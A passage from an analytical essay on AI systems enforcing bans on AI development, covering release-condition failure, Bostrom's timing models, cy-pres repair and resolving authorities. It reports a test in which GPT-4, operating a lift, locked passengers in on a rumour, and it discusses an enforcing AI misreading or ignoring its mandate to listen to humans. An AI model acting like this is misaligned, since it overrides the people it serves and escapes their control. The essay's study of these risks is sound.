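Technological maturity means having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom considers the other three classes comparable in seriousness to extinction, because each could mean losing a similarly enormous amount of future value. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* applies the same idea to one person's life, counting a life sentence in prison as a terminal outcome along with death.

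If a worldwide ban on powerful AI could never be lifted, it would fit the definition of permanent stagnation fairly well. Bostrom's examples of what a mature civilisation could do include creating superintelligent artificial minds. He also uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology, and suggests that permanently preventing people from transforming their own nature might be an existential catastrophe. His suggestion would apply to an AI that kept blocking the training runs of people who had merged with their machines.

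On this view, both mistakes can be final, so avoiding an irreversible act does not by itself make the closed default cautious. The view also gives some support to setting L equal to G. But Bostrom's comparison assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks it far worse to kill eight billion people than to leave them living much as they do now would set L well above G.

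A ban also has to last for ever, or nearly so, to count as permanent stagnation. A ban that ended after a thousand years would be a delay, and Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about how harmful delay is.

### Ten million years, or a few months

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian who counts every possible life should give reducing existential risk priority over settling space quickly. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the region around our galaxy would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives, even if they were all biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that, for such a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

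In the formula, a year of delay therefore loses at most about a billionth of G. With s = 0.9 and L = G, the break-even delay is about 110 million years. A closed default is then far better than an open one unless the ban never ends, in which case it is far worse. Avoiding permanent deadlock therefore matters far more than shortening the wait.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does the calculation for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching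 increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97%.

The formula gives the same result. L is the 40 years that people lose in a disaster, G is the 1,360 years they gain from a safe launch, and f is 1 because the alternative is never launching. Staying closed is better only if s is below about 3%.

The 97% depends heavily on how people value distant years. If they discount each future year by 3%, the formula in Bostrom's appendix gives a cut-off of about 44%.

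People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Without discounting, expected remaining life is greatest after a wait of

t* = (1/r) ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. With a starting risk of 20%, it is about eight months. Bostrom also gives results for a 3% discount rate, including the following.

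| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | 612 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, waiting makes an unsafe technology safe, while in the simpler formula it only gives people time to find out whether the technology is safe. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are mostly modest, but that depends on research making steady progress, which a deadlocked ban might prevent. Without steady progress, the best choice is either to launch at once or to wait for decades or centuries, depending on the starting risk, which nobody knows precisely.

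The rate of progress is just as uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. He models an AI company that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling while delaying development by no more than a year. His scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. No policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

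Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after researchers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deployment. If he is right, Hanemann's assumption of independent learning does not hold, and a ban that stops people from building such a system also takes away their best chance to make it safe.

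The 2026 paper also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Bostrom thinks this risk is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, since there would be nowhere left to continue the work. He describes how a ban could go on without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, after which a new group will prefer the same. The people who had to repair a ban's lifting condition might procrastinate in this way, although an AI enforcing the written condition would not.

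### Objections to counting only people now alive

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's 2026 conclusion reckless. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and considers people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he concedes that requiring everyone to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a complete ban.

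Consent matters because lifting a ban imposes a risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. The formula includes only the size of the risk. But keeping a ban also imposes a delay on people, and someone with a fatal illness may never have consented to wait.

A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a related objection: by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another defended the paper's focus on people now alive, arguing that most people's behaviour, including how few children they have, shows little concern for the distant future. The first commenter replied that almost any politician would think it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

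Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the restricted view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different ethical theories have seats and bargain. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the paper's advice to move quickly towards AGI. Readers could easily take that advice as a recommendation, although Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

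The critics argue mainly against hurrying, which doesn't imply that a ban should last forever. Haggstrom's test would let people end one. Under both Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 calculations, permanently banning a technology that is probably safe would be an enormous loss. The two calculations differ on whether fifty years of deadlock would be trivial or disastrous.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds everybody's losses together, so it doesn't show who bears them. On Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate, somebody expected to live five more years has about a 14% chance of surviving a ten-year extension of the ban, compared with about 85% for somebody expected to live 60 more. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. The opposite follows if years beyond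 about 70 add little to a life, because the young then have the most to lose from a disaster. He rejects that view because it seems to depend on how unpleasant old age is now.

The formula also assumes that staying closed does no harm if release would have been unsafe. A ban can leave people exposed to other dangers that the technology might have reduced, such as pandemics. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs such background risks against the risk of deployment, and he was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a deployment risk of a few per cent. AI-enforced bans also need surveillance and force, and the formula does not count the harm these do while the ban lasts.

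It also cannot settle which moral view to use. A year's delay loses about 2.5% of G if only living people count, because about one person in forty dies each year in Bostrom's model. It loses less than a billionth of G if all possible future people count. Averaging the two views would require a common unit of value, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A moral parliament might reach a compromise more easily. Delegates for future people could accept a long wait but not a permanent one, and delegates for the living would want the condition repaired soon, so both would vote to make repair easier.

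The AI's estimate of s may also be wrong. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a very small risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is flawed. Suppose the AI calculates a 0.1% risk from release, but there is a 5% chance that its method is unsound, in which case the risk is 50%. The overall risk is then about 2.6%, or 26 times the AI's figure. If each year of delay loses 1% of G and L = G, the break-even delay rises from about five weeks to more than two and a half years.

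A conceptual shift makes this kind of error more likely, because the shift that made the release condition undefined may also have invalidated the AI's estimate. If "AI system" no longer has a clear meaning, an estimate that AI systems are 90% likely to be safe relies on the same unclear term as the ban. The chance of repair is also hard to estimate, and people may be too optimistic about it, as Congress was about its nuclear waste repository.

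When people can still correct a mistake, Saltzer and Schroeder's point about wrongful refusals favours the fail-closed default, especially since a fatal release might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

These problems make the formula more useful to people choosing a default in advance than to an AI deciding when to release. If an AI could estimate s reliably after a conceptual shift, the drafters could have made a high value of s the release condition and would not have needed the auditors.

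## Letting the AI repair a broken condition by its purpose

A fail-closed or fail-open default does not depend on why people wanted the ban. An enforcing AI could instead use purpose-based repair, replacing a broken condition with the one that best serves the ban's purpose. If this worked, a budget cut that broke the condition would neither lift the ban nor make it permanent. Courts have long repaired charitable gifts in a similar way, and AI researchers have studied some of the abilities an AI would need, though mostly for other uses.

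### Five steps after an institute closes

If a government closes the only institute whose certificates count, nobody can satisfy the rule about auditors. The AI could then repair the rule in five steps.

1. Establish that the condition has failed. No certificate can exist, whatever the auditors think of the systems, so the lack of one is no longer evidence of danger.
2. Recover the reason for the ban. The wording of the rule, and any records of its drafting, suggest that people feared systems whose goals nobody could check.
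3. List candidate replacements.
4. Choose the candidate closest to the original, which here means the one that changes least apart from the part that broke.
5. Test that candidate on cases whose answers everybody agrees on. If it gets one wrong, go back to the list.

The table tries four candidates on three cases. For the last candidate, assume that the twenty years have passed.

| Replacement condition | Every auditor verifies the system's goals | One auditor finds a hidden goal | Nobody has examined the system |
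|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreed answer* | *Lift* | *Keep* | *Keep* |
| A new institute certifies under the old rules | Lift | Keep | Keep |
| Every auditor signs a public statement | Lift | Keep | Keep |
| Most auditors sign a public statement | Lift | Lift | Keep |
| Twenty years pass without an accident | Lift | Lift | Lift |

The first two candidates pass the test. A new institute would be closest to the original, but somebody has to found it, and the government that closed the old one may refuse. The AI might therefore prefer the signed statement. But if the old institute also checked whether developers had bribed the auditors, the statement would lack that protection, and the test would miss the loss because none of the three cases covers it.

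If instead the auditors have died out, the choice depends on the second step. The wording fits two possible reasons for requiring human auditors. Machines could replace them if the drafters only wanted somebody competent to look for hidden goals, but not if the drafters wrote "human" because they wanted people to have the final say.

### What a court must find before it redirects a gift

Cy-pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", is the doctrine that lets courts change the purpose of a charitable trust. *Charitable Gift Economy* (2015) describes the traditional test, under which a court must find three things:

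- the trust is a valid charitable trust
- its purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable
- the donor had a general charitable intention, beyond the particular purpose they named

The court then picks a new purpose close to the old one. For example, one donor left money to help travellers passing through St Louis on their way to settle the West. Once the frontier had gone, a court changed the terms.

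*Beyond Donor Intent* explains that if nobody can show a general intention, the trust fails and the money goes back to the donor or, more often, the donor's estate. For a ban, the equivalent question is whether the drafters would have accepted any substitute. If a state agreed to the ban only because it trusted one particular institute, no replacement would be close enough, and the AI would have to use its default. A ban therefore still needs a default, though the AI will need it less often if it can repair broken conditions.

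Courts can struggle to tell what a donor intended. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave Fisk University in Tennessee a collection of 101 artworks on condition that it never sell them. When the university ran short of money and asked to change the terms, a trial court concluded that she had specifically intended to deny Fisk the power to dispose of the collection. An appeals court decided that she had wanted to promote the study of art in Nashville and the South, which left room for a change. The dispute took six years. Donors rarely imagine their purpose failing, so a court often has to guess what they would have wanted if they had thought about it. People drafting a ban could spare the AI some of this guesswork by writing down their reasons and saying whether they would accept a substitute.

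### The Buck Trust

The second part of the test, that the purpose must have failed, matters most for an AI enforcing a ban. A Californian court applied it strictly in 1986. The law professor Harvey Dale, who had interviewed some of the people involved, recounts the case in detail in *The Buck Trust* (1987).

Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left most of her estate to charity on condition that trustees spend it in Marin County, north of San Francisco. The bequest consisted largely of oil shares valued at about $170 each for tax purposes. In 1979, Shell bought them for $3,665 each, which gave the trust more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served five counties. According to the foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, it was soon giving far more to Marin, the richest county in the area, than to the other four combined.

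The foundation had a "variance power" to change a gift's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984, four members voted for a change, two against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a court to apply cy-pres. It argued that spending all the money in Marin was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", but did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs or that spending the money there was illegal or impossible.

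The judge refused to hear evidence about greater needs in other counties. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned its role in the trust. Some other parties kept asking for the change, so the judge still had to rule. He held that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability". The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

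The foundation probably knew better than Buck where the money would do most good, but the court refused its request because people could still carry out her purpose. An enforcing AI needs the same restriction, so that it can repair a condition only when the condition has actually failed. Suppose the AI develops a software test that detects hidden goals more reliably than any auditor. Even if it is right about the test, it may not replace the condition while the auditors and their institute still function, because the condition has not failed.

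The judge's exclusion of evidence suggests a way to enforce this. The AI could decide whether the condition has failed without considering the benefits of lifting the ban, because those benefits don't affect whether auditors can still issue certificates. It would consider the ban's purpose only after finding a failure.

The Buck ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a trial court and nobody appealed. It also annoyed many reformers, and model trust rules written since 2000 let courts step in when the original purpose has become "wasteful". But even these rules don't allow a change that would merely be a "better use" of the money. The standard for changing a ban's conditions should probably be stricter still, because mistakenly lifting a ban might be irreversible, whereas if a court redirects charitable money badly, another court can send next year's income somewhere else. Under a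 stricter standard, the AI would have to go on enforcing some conditions that are merely bad.

### Carrying a concept into a world that lacks it

The condition broken by the institute's closure is fairly easy to repair because everyone still knows what auditors and AI systems are. Repair is harder if people have merged with their machines, because the AI must then apply the term "AI system" to a world that contains nothing quite like one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, discusses his work on this kind of problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, explains how a concept or goal defined in one context might extend safely to a more general one.

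In a forum post, Armstrong and Gorman call it "model splintering" when concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in another. If a machine's goal relied on those concepts, the result is "value splintering". "Concept extrapolation" means extending a concept from the old model to the new one, which de Blanc's translation method does for a small class of models. Armstrong's overview, *concept extrapolation key posts*, mentions the extreme case of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. He argues that machines will have to extrapolate, whether or not the result makes much sense, because their training examples never cover every situation.

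In the drafters' world, an AI system was built by people, ran on computers, could be copied by anybody with the files, had goals that were hard to check, and was not any person's mind. After the merger, a person might run partly on computers and be easy to copy, so the AI has to work out which of these features justified the ban. The ban should cover that person's next training run if the danger was a powerful mind with unverifiable goals, but perhaps not if the danger was a mind that no human life had shaped. People have always had goals that nobody could verify, and the drafters did not propose to audit them.

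Testing the two definitions on agreed cases would not help, because those cases all come from the old world, where both definitions gave the same answers. The fifth step of a repair can therefore remove bad candidates, but it cannot choose between candidates that differ only in new situations. A cautious AI could keep every candidate that passes and lift the ban only when all of them are met, as under the every-translation rule. That may take much longer than meeting any one of them.

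### Five models and 56 rules

Repair also depends on how an AI reads rules, which researchers have begun to measure. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five openly available language models to judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with a rule. They adapted 56 rules from principles Anthropic published for its Claude models and tried them all on 1,000 conversations, then tested the five rules that caused the most disagreement on 5,000.

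They measured disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. If all five models agree, D is 0. If they split four to one, it is about 0.72, and if they split three to two, about 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, the share was above 85%. One of those two required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

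The researchers then gave the models one of 12 methods of interpretation adapted from legal practice. One method was to read a rule narrowly, close to its text, and another was to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. The models usually disagreed less when all five used the same method, though for some rules only a few of the methods had an effect. Without instructions, all five leaned towards broad readings on average. For a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, broad readings dominated entirely.

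This tendency could undermine the safeguard from the Buck case. An AI that reads rules broadly by default may start to follow a condition's purpose while the condition still works, and this repair could go unnoticed. Designers could tell the AI to apply a working condition narrowly and to consider its purpose only after it fails. The experiment suggests that such instructions would help, but not equally for every rule.

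In a second experiment, another model rewrote five rules to make them less ambiguous. The judge was now a single model using each of the 12 methods in turn. Disagreement almost vanished:

| Original rule | D before | Rewritten rule | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and similar cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" it | 0.027 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

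Most of the seven people who compared these versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a chatbot that stays silent about torture satisfies the second version of the first rule but arguably not the original, and "reduce" is weaker than "minimize". As He and colleagues acknowledge, a rule that judges agree on may no longer match what its author intended. An AI that repaired a ban by searching for wording nobody could dispute might choose a clear condition that was too easy to meet.

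The experiment used ordinary chat conversations and models that newer ones have since overtaken, so its exact figures are weak evidence about a future enforcing AI. The paper also includes an anecdote closer to a ban. The researchers asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming humans or letting them come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple now wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift on the basis of this rumour. When the researchers said that time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good, a test that nobody had given it.

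An AI can also hide the ambiguity it is supposed to repair. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can refer to changing how land looks, maintaining it or altering the environment. A model that gives one definition presents a choice among these meanings as a fact about English, and leaves out the rival readings on which the dispute depends. An enforcing AI should therefore have to publish its full list of candidate conditions and its reasons for each rejection.

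### Restarting the original judges

An institution could try to keep the drafters available to ask, instead of guessing what they would have wanted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe such a scheme in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether AGI could let an institution pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. One of their example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

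They point out that written texts preserve too little of what their authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. They propose storing the goal as one or more minds instead. These could be emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, or AI systems that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. When an unclear case came up, the institution would start one of these minds from its original stored state, tell it what it needed to know and ask it for a decision. Because the mind would start afresh each time, its values would not have had centuries to drift.

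The necessary facts might still change its values, or somebody might present them in a slanted way. The institution would therefore start several copies and inform them differently, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and they would all compare their conclusions. The scheme uses three signs that a judge's values may have drifted:

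- The informed judge wants something that plainly contradicts values the original had stated clearly.
- A short but faithful summary of the informed judge's wishes or reasoning convinces a less-informed copy that the judge has abandoned a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

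For the closed institute, the copies would probably all accept a signed statement from the auditors. The merged people would be a harder test. There the copies might show the third sign, exempting the grandmother if they first heard about her family life but not if they first heard what her machinery could do.

If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that was worse than the best but definitely not catastrophic. It could also build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep the judges away from it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry, technological progress and social change to prevent unclear cases from arising.

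An AI enforcing the ban on AI systems could preserve the meanings of "AI system" and "auditor" by forbidding people to merge with machines and forbidding governments to close institutes. The release condition would stay well defined, but people would lose much of the future the ban was supposed to protect, and the result might be close to Bostrom's permanent stagnation. Forethought presents these methods as feasible, not desirable, and hopes that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions. It also warns that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI judges might have interests too.

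### Whoever repairs the condition can lift the ban

An AI that is allowed to rewrite the release condition can lift the ban at any time by choosing a condition the world already meets, or make the ban permanent by choosing one nobody can meet. Even an honest AI would face pressure, because a developer who could not satisfy the auditors would only have to convince the AI that the auditors' test had broken.

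Several restrictions would make this harder. The drafters could list in advance what counts as a failure, such as an empty group of auditors or a closed certifying body. They could also divide the work, as the law does with charitable trusts, where the trustees ask for a change, the attorney general may object and a court decides. One AI could report the failure, another could propose a repair, and a human body could approve it. The drafters could also let the AI adopt a replacement condition on its own authority only if that condition is not yet met. This rule would need a minimum waiting period, since otherwise the AI could choose a condition that was about to be met.

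These restrictions would not stop several copies of the same AI from making the same mistake or favoring the same outcome. They would also work badly for unforeseen failures, which are likely to include conceptual shifts. A longer list of failures leaves fewer bans in deadlock but gives the AI more ways to avoid a condition that still works.

Discretion may also make people less willing to agree to a ban. Dale reports that Buck's lawyer testified he would not have recommended the San Francisco Foundation if he had known about its variance power. Months after the ruling, an association of community foundations advertised for donations, promising that a gift would always carry out its original purpose without mentioning variance powers. States negotiating a ban might be similarly reluctant if they learned that the enforcer could replace the condition they had agreed to.

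### Judges who have to learn before they can judge

Restarting the original judges assumes that they can understand a new world and keep their old values. But a judge from before the merger would have to learn what merged people are like before deciding whether the ban should cover them, and what it learned might reasonably change its view of what was dangerous. Forethought's paper discusses this difficulty and says that whether a change counts as drift or as an appropriate response to new information depends on the goal.

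The second sign of drift is especially awkward because it lets a less-informed judge reject a better-informed one. Someone from 1850 who heard an accurate summary of modern views on marriage might be certain that a descendant had betrayed the family's values, even if the descendant was right. A ban that relied on this test would favour the founders' first reactions over their considered ones. That bias may be sensible for a dangerous technology, but it is another fail-closed default and could lead to the same deadlock.

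Adding more copies of the judge also doesn't fix an error they all share. If each of 11 judges has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the original judge misunderstood the danger, and every copy inherits that misunderstanding, the vote will be wrong at least 10% of the time however many copies take part. Giving the copies different information can reveal that a verdict depends on the briefing, but it can't reveal a mistake that none of the briefings corrects.

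A defender of the scheme can fairly reply that the alternatives are worse. A court that guesses at a dead donor's wishes consults what one legal critic called a "phantom testator", who consents to whatever the court does. A restarted judge can at least disagree. The scheme seems most useful when the judges have little to learn, as when an institute has closed, and least useful when concepts have changed deeply, which is when a ban is hardest to interpret.

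### Misreading the instruction to listen

The AI Nanny's mandate to listen to "intelligent, thoughtful humans" may not be enough to correct a bad repair. People could tell the AI that it had chosen the wrong condition, but Goertzel concedes that it might misread the mandate itself. It could also misread any further instruction about how to interpret the mandate.

The mandate also uses terms that can become undefined. If people have merged with their machines, the AI may be as unsure about who counts as a "human" as it is about what counts as an AI system. It could then ignore the merged people's objections for the same reason that it blocks their training runs. To keep the mandate working, a drafter would have to define whom the AI must listen to without relying on the concept most likely to change.

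The experiment by He and colleagues gives some evidence that such instructions are hard to apply consistently. The five rules on which the models disagreed most included one to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control" and another to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". A designer might well have hoped to rely on these two rules when every other rule had become unclear.

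Goertzel answers that the Nanny need not be perfectly safe, only better than the alternatives. The early trials he recommends would help with misreadings that appear quickly, but they could not show how the machine would interpret "thoughtful humans" two centuries later, when it would already have the power to ignore those humans.

A command that the AI must obey without judging its merits would avoid this problem. For example, the drafters could require the AI to suspend any repair that a specified body votes to reject. The AI would still have to recognise the body and its votes, but it would not have to decide whether the objection was thoughtful. The drafters would have to decide who sits on that body and what replaces it if it disappears.

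## Which people should decide when a condition fails

A ban's resolving authority is whoever decides what happens when a release condition is undefined. The AI enforcing the ban could take this role, but it would then control the ban as well as enforce it. The main human candidates are the ban's founders, an expert body, the states that agreed to the ban, a court, and the public living under it.

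### Five candidates

A resolving authority should have a legitimate claim to decide for everybody, understand the world as it is when the condition fails, and resist capture by people with a stake in the decision. It also has to still exist at that point. The entries below are rough judgements about a ban that lasts a century or more.

| Candidate | Legitimacy | Understanding of the changed world | Resistance to capture | Still there in a century? |
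|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | High at first, then fading | Poor | Fair while they live | No |
| Expert body | Low | Best | Poor if industry employs the experts | Only if somebody keeps funding it |
| Member states | Fairly high | Depends on their advisers | Poor, since each has its own interests | Mostly, perhaps under new names |
| Court | Moderate | Limited to the evidence people bring | Fairly good | Probably |
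| Public | Highest | Uneven | Hard to bribe, easier to mislead | Yes, but people may dispute who belongs |

The founders know why they wanted the ban, and for a few decades people can ask them. After they die, nobody can consult them unless an institution has stored copies of them to restart as judges. Their claim to decide also weakens, because by then most people living under the ban never chose them.

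Experts would probably understand the change best, but governments may not want to be bound by their decisions. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would relax a limit on AI training. If the council had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, he expects some governments to disagree with it about which risks matter, since one might worry mostly about mass unemployment and another about AI systems escaping control. Governments might also be more or less cautious than the council. They would see its power as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to sign an agreement. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of agreed problems, but a conceptual shift could make the list as outdated as the release condition.

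States have the clearest legal power. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. But every state has an interest in whether the ban is lifted. A state whose companies were ahead when the ban began might gain from lifting it, while a state whose companies were behind might gain from keeping it.

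A court hears both sides and must give reasons for its decision, and its judges usually gain nothing from either outcome. Judges are also practiced at deciding whether an old word covers a new thing. They are less suited to choosing a new safety test, and they may avoid the political part of a question, as the US Supreme Court did when it declined to investigate California's true motive for banning new reactors.

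The public faces the danger of lifting the ban and the burden of keeping it, so it has the best claim to decide. But a worldwide vote on whether the term "AI system" still means anything would be hard to run well, and whoever wrote the question would have a lot of influence over the result.

### The AGI clause

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how quickly the party with authority to rule on a condition can change. The analogy is loose because the condition would have ended a licence rather than a ban, and that party had to decide whether the condition was met, not what to do if it failed. But a great deal of money depended on a term that nobody could define well.

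*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), an unofficial copy of an item from The Verge, the 2019 contract used almost the same definition as the charter. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the same item.

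The meaning of this definition could change even if its wording stays the same. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, so that task makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work and the tasks machines still cannot do make up a larger one. AI systems could therefore keep improving for years and still fall just short of doing "most economically valuable work."

In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover an AGI system. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, said that having a board on which most members would have no shares in OpenAI was a safeguard. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the arrangement was unusual but legal, and warned that Microsoft's interests could conflict directly with the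 nonprofit's.

Later that month, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Within a week Altman was back, and of the six people who were supposed to recognise AGI, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft had no seat, but GeekWire found messages in court filings in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, rejected candidates for the new board. The company with the most to lose from a finding of AGI had therefore helped to screen the people who would make it. The filings are a partial record selected by Musk's side, and none of the messages GeekWire quotes concern the AGI clause.

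The test had apparently changed as well. The Information reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the older definition, not a replacement for it. Profit is easier to measure than whether systems outperform people at most work, but it isn't a measure of the same thing. Somebody would still have needed to make a forecast, because the test was whether systems could generate the money, not whether they had.

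Under terms that OpenAI (2025) published that October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel came out of nearly a year of talks with Microsoft, which Fortune (2025) called the main obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring. The talks also made the panel's answer matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Several terms still depended on AGI, including these:

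- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement gave no final date.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would stay exclusive until AGI. So would the right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models.

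If the panel never met, the research rights would therefore still have ended, but the revenue share might have continued indefinitely. The panel also could not act until OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement did not specify who would choose its members.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later, they amended the contract again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, agrees and adds that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty to announce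 AGI. The change arose from a commercial dispute more than from progress in AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract.

Replacing a vague event with a date made sense for the two companies. But OpenAI had originally explained the exclusion as leaving AGI for "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity", and the rest of humanity had no part in the negotiations. States that agreed to a ban could likewise give up a protection meant for people who had no part in their negotiations.

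### Naming an authority in words that can fail

The drafters have to name whichever authority they choose, using the same present-day concepts as the rest of the ban. A clause that reads "a majority of member states shall decide" depends on what "state" and "member" mean. One that reads "the public shall vote" depends on who counts as a person, which is unclear if people have merged with their machines and can copy themselves before an election.

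The drafters could add backup clauses, each applying if the one before it fails, but every new clause uses terms that can fail too. Backups protect fairly well against small accidents, such as the closure of one court, but much less against an upheaval large enough to change what "court", "state" and "election" all mean.

When a condition fails, the people involved often agree on what to do. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of that year. The treaty had no clause for this, but the governments concerned wanted to keep it, so in 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol with the United States in which they took over the Soviet obligations.

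The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that such chains of rules end in a "rule of recognition", which every legal system has and which officials use to identify the other rules. This rule exists because officials follow it, not because a further rule makes it valid. If Hart is right, a resolving authority does not need an endless series of clauses behind it, so long as the people who carry out its decisions accept it.

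An AI enforcer undermines this solution because a decision takes effect only if the AI carries it out. Five governments could agree on who had succeeded a vanished superpower, but the AI would keep enforcing the ban until its own program recognised the successor. Drafters could try to avoid words by giving secret digital keys to ten trustees and having the AI obey any seven of them. A key never becomes undefined, but it can be lost or stolen, and after a century the AI could not tell whether the holders were the kind of people the drafters had in mind.

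### Two failures on Ethereum

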